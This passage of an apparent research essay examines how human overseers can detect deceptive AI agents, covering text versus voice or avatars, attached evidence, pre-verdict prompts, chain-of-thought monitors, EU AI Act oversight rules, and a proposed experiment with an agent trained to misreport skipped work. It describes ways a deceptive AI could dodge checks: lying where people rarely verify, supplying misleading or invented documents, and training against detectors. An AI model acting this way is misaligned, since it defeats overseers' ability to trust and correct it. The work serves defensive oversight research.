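Changing the channel could plausibly produce the second or third row, with fewer false alarms or more missed lies, but most flags would still be wrong. To still catch 5 lies and have half the flags be right, the overseer could wrongly flag only 5 honest answers. That requires a d′ of about 2.6, more than ten times the average for human lies.

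The rates for AI speakers may differ, and an AI system may not spread its lies evenly. Bond and DePaulo expected that liars who can choose when to lie would do so where people are most trusting. An AI system that could predict which answers people check might lie in the ones they are unlikely to check, so overseers should choose some checks at random.

Overseers also struggle to stay alert when lies are rare. AISI's cognitive-science agenda includes the question of how to help auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable work. Developers could mix in some answers they know to be deceptive. This would keep overseers in practice and show how many lies they catch, though they might just learn to recognise the planted ones.

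### Voice, avatar or plain text

Plain text is a sensible default for routine approval of an agent's work. People are only slightly less accurate at detecting human lies when they read than when they watch, and the voice in a simple speech pipeline adds no evidence of lying beyond the words. Text probably also removes some of the persuasive effect of a voice and face. These reasons support text as a default, but they don't show that people catch more AI lies by reading.

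Navajas Fernández and colleagues describe earlier research in which crude animation made avatars harder to read and more tiring to follow, while people trusted avatars more when they looked more realistic. Those avatars represented people. If the same holds for AI systems, better animation would save overseers effort but also increase their trust in dishonest reports.

A developer could also have a second model rewrite each answer in a neutral style, without flattery, urgency or a persona. How people think of an AI can affect how much they rely on it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI in writing tasks when it was presented as having values.

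Rewriting could destroy evidence, though. In the festival game, the lying copy of GPT-4.1 hedged more than the truthful one, and a neutral rewrite might delete the hedges. It might also remove contradictions. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself.

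AISI's agenda suggests paraphrasing for another purpose, to let people audit work that contains sensitive information. Until someone tests whether an AI's tone or confidence helps people judge its answers, a rewriting tool should not change claims, numbers or hedges, and the overseer should be able to open the original.

### Questioning the AI or reading the record

In five experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled, people judged speakers to be more truthful when talking with them than when only observing them (d = .26). In 11 experiments that compared accuracy, people who talked with the speaker did slightly better than observers (d = .286 against .209), but the difference was not significant. In the wider literature, however, they were about two percentage points less accurate than observers.

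All the speakers were human. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to imply that the person in front of them is a liar. An overseer might feel less awkward about accusing software, so the effect might be smaller with an AI.

Live questions are still useful because they can clear up confusion and produce statements that someone can check. AISI's agenda covers whether questioning a more capable model helps people judge its answers, and whether people choose informative questions.

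One way to keep the questions without the added trust is to have one person question the agent and another, who has never talked with it, read the record and give the verdict. This proposal is inferred from experiments with human liars, and nobody appears to have tested it with an AI. It also takes two people's time, and the reader may need to send back further questions. The extra work is easier to justify for access to a payment system than for a routine code review.

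Having another AI ask the questions would be cheaper. However, AISI's agenda raises the possibility that people ignore such assistants or follow them uncritically, so a developer would need to measure both.

### Attaching evidence

AI systems often mention evidence without supplying it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot mentioned research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Users asked for supporting evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Some may also have checked elsewhere, which the transcripts would not show.

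Kim and colleagues tested the effect of including sources in an answer. They gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared AI answers, some of them wrong. The table adds a d′ calculated from the acceptance rates, counting a rejected wrong answer as a hit.

| Attached to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
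| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first two values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources alone raised d′ by about 0.5, which is twice the average person's d′ for detecting human lies. Explanations made people accept more of both the correct and incorrect answers.

Of the 308 people who had sources, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But people chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

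The AI's errors were also honest mistakes, and the links were genuine and mostly relevant. A deceptive system could select misleading documents or invent them. The oversight tool should therefore fetch logs and documents itself instead of relying on the agent to attach them.

Showing the evidence in the same window may help when people don't click through to sources. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two supporting documents that opened inside the page. They most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation.

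In an early trial by Warren and colleagues, some participants concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers changed the task to draw people back to the AI's output, but an oversight tool could encourage people to concentrate on the documents. It could show the evidence first and hide the agent's explanation until the overseer asks for it. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest placing sources above explanations.

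The best evidence about code is often the result of running it. Students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved faulty programs that passed the students' own simple tests, so an oversight tool should also run tests that the agent has not seen. For a physical task, the tool can show the original images from more than one angle. These additions take computing time and may show auditors log data they don't have permission to see.

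Recordings need proof of origin as well. A digital signature can show which account or device a voice message came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature would help expose a forged approval from the finance director, but a false report from an agent could still have a valid signature.

### Prompts before a verdict

Evidence helps overseers only if they look at it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who absorbed little of it tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after checking the chatbot's response, while those who absorbed more kept returning to the response. These habits may not have caused the difference, but it may help to have overseers write down what a finished job should include before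 they open the agent's report.

Designers can also delay the AI's recommendation or make people decide before they see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective measures frustrating.

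Ghosh and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One kind made people identify the assumptions behind the plan, and the other made them consider what would happen if a step changed. Some people answered both kinds, and others had no prompt.

People accepted the fewest faulty drafts with the assumptions prompt and the most with the what-if prompt. Only the difference between these two prompts was significant for overreliance, so neither was reliably better than no prompt. People still rated the what-if prompt as more helpful.

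Ghosh and colleagues favour the assumptions prompt, but their raw and adjusted results conflict. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the order of all four groups reversed, and the assumptions group went from most accurate to least accurate. People also did worse on tasks with planted errors in the raw results but better in the adjusted results. These reversals could mean that someone swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in one analysis. Until this is resolved, the experiment gives little guidance on which prompt to use.

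A prompt that tells overseers which record to inspect is a safer choice than one that tells them to think harder. For example, before approving the code review, the overseer might have to open the log entries for three files that the tool picks at random. None of these experiments tested such a prompt, so this recommendation rests on what the log can reveal. Developers should also measure whether people do the check, because a prompt can make them more doubtful without leading them to inspect the record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes for this reason.

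Raters who are given longer to reflect would produce fewer ratings, and AISI's agenda raises the question of whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. It also cites work suggesting that people should spend little time on very easy or very hard choices. A compulsory delay therefore makes more sense for actions that are hard to reverse than for every approval.

### Written reasoning and internal readings

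Overseers can also inspect the reasoning that many AI systems write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that because developers do not usually train this reasoning directly, it can reveal an intention to misbehave that training would discourage in the final answer. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and pass suspicious cases to a person. Lie detectors that read a model's internal states could also warn overseers.

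Both sources may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected.

AISI's *Interpretability* agenda lists basic open questions about internal detectors. A detector may respond to any false statement rather than to an intention to deceive, and one that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Training a model against a detector could also make the detector less effective, as happened in some of Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

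Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to open the log, but innocent-looking reasoning doesn't justify skipping it. Showing every overseer the full text could even do harm if people accept more wrong answers because the reasoning reads well, as they did with Kim and colleagues' explanations. This is an inference, because those explanations were part of the answers. A monitor could read everything and show the overseer only the relevant passages, which would reduce the risk and save time but make the overseer dependent on the monitor.

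### When text is impractical

Overseers who are driving or blind can't rely on reading a screen, but they can still avoid a voice that the AI controls. The AI can produce text, which separate software chosen by the overseer reads aloud in a plain voice. The AI could still write urgent words, but it couldn't add an urgent tone. Screen readers for blind people already work this way, and they let the listener repeat or search a passage.

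This arrangement is harder with a model that generates speech directly, because the tool would have to transcribe the speech and read it out again. Listening is also slower than reading, so spoken reports need to be short. If the evidence is an image, a person or system other than the agent under review should describe it.

The right design also depends on the stakes. A voice assistant can reasonably read out a weather forecast, but it could hold a large payment until the user reaches a screen or a second person confirms it. A helper could go through the record with overseers who read poorly.

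People supervising a robot have to watch it move, and its movements are useful evidence of what it is doing. An apologetic face doesn't provide such evidence, so a designer can leave it off and provide camera footage and sensor logs instead. In an emergency, nobody has time to judge whether a robot's explanation is honest, so the supervisor needs a physical stop control and rules, agreed beforehand, about what the robot may do without approval. People can review the footage and logs afterwards.

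If a supposed manager phones about an emergency, the overseer can listen for signs of forgery, then hang up and call the manager on a known number. These suggestions are practical inferences that the experiments on channels did not test in real emergencies or with blind overseers.

### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. A company's code-reviewing agent would probably not count as high-risk. The article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in one annex and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

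*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse that output and halt the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

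The article does not prescribe a channel, so a provider could use text, a voice or an avatar. But it requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. An avatar that made overseers more trusting would work against this aim, though awareness alone may not correct their verdicts.

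*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A warning about automation bias might satisfy a checklist. An experiment would have overseers use the actual interface on cases with known answers and measure how many errors they caught and how many good outputs they rejected.

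### An experiment on the main question

A similar experiment could show whether text helps people detect deception by an AI. In a closed test environment that recorded every action, researchers would train an AI agent to give false reports about work it had skipped. They would collect honest and deceptive reports of similar length on the same kinds of task. They could identify the false reports from the log, and these would be unlikely to be honest mistakes because the agent had been trained to give them.

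Each judge would be randomly assigned to receive the reports as text, as speech or from an avatar, with identical words in all three. The study would need two kinds of AI speaker. The first would write text and convert it to speech, so any difference between channels would come from how people react to a voice or face. The second would generate speech directly, so the sound itself might also contain signs of deception. For this second kind, the researchers would record the speech first and then transcribe it for the judges who read.

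Half the judges in each channel would also have the agent's log. This would show whether access to evidence matters more than the channel. All judges would state their confidence and decide whether to approve a request from the agent, because a channel could affect approval without affecting accuracy.

The number of judges needed in each channel is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

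δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of judges' scores. The two numbers in brackets give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each judge assesses 16 reports, half of them deceptive, chance alone makes σ about 12.5 percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference then requires about 270 judges per channel. Two groups of 41 judges, the typical number in Bond and DePaulo's review, could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

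The reports add uncertainty too, because hearing a voice may make some lies easier to detect and others harder. If the channel's effect varied between reports with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation would raise the number of judges needed with a pool of 400 reports to about 350 per channel, or 1,050 for all three channels with one type of speaker and no log. Testing both types of speaker, with and without the log, would take about 4,200 judges if each comparison had to be equally precise.

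A test with equal numbers of lies and truthful reports would be an efficient way to measure how well people tell them apart, but it would not show how people behave when lies are rare. Measuring a change of three percentage points in the hit rate takes about 4,360 judgements of lies per channel, however common the lies are. The table assumes that each judge assesses 100 reports and spends two minutes on each.

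| Share of reports that are deceptive | Judges per channel | Hours of judging per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87 | 290 |
| 10% | 436 | 1,450 |
| 1% | 4,360 | 14,500 |

A practical plan would use equal numbers of honest and deceptive reports for the main comparison, then repeat the text and avatar conditions with 10% lies. A smaller group of judges, 300 per channel, could work with 1% lies. This smaller test would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more in the share of lies caught, but it would show whether judges' attention drops sharply when almost every report is honest.

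If judges detected more lies by listening, the researchers would still need to train the agent on the judges' verdicts and repeat the test with new judges, because the training might remove the cues the first judges had heard.
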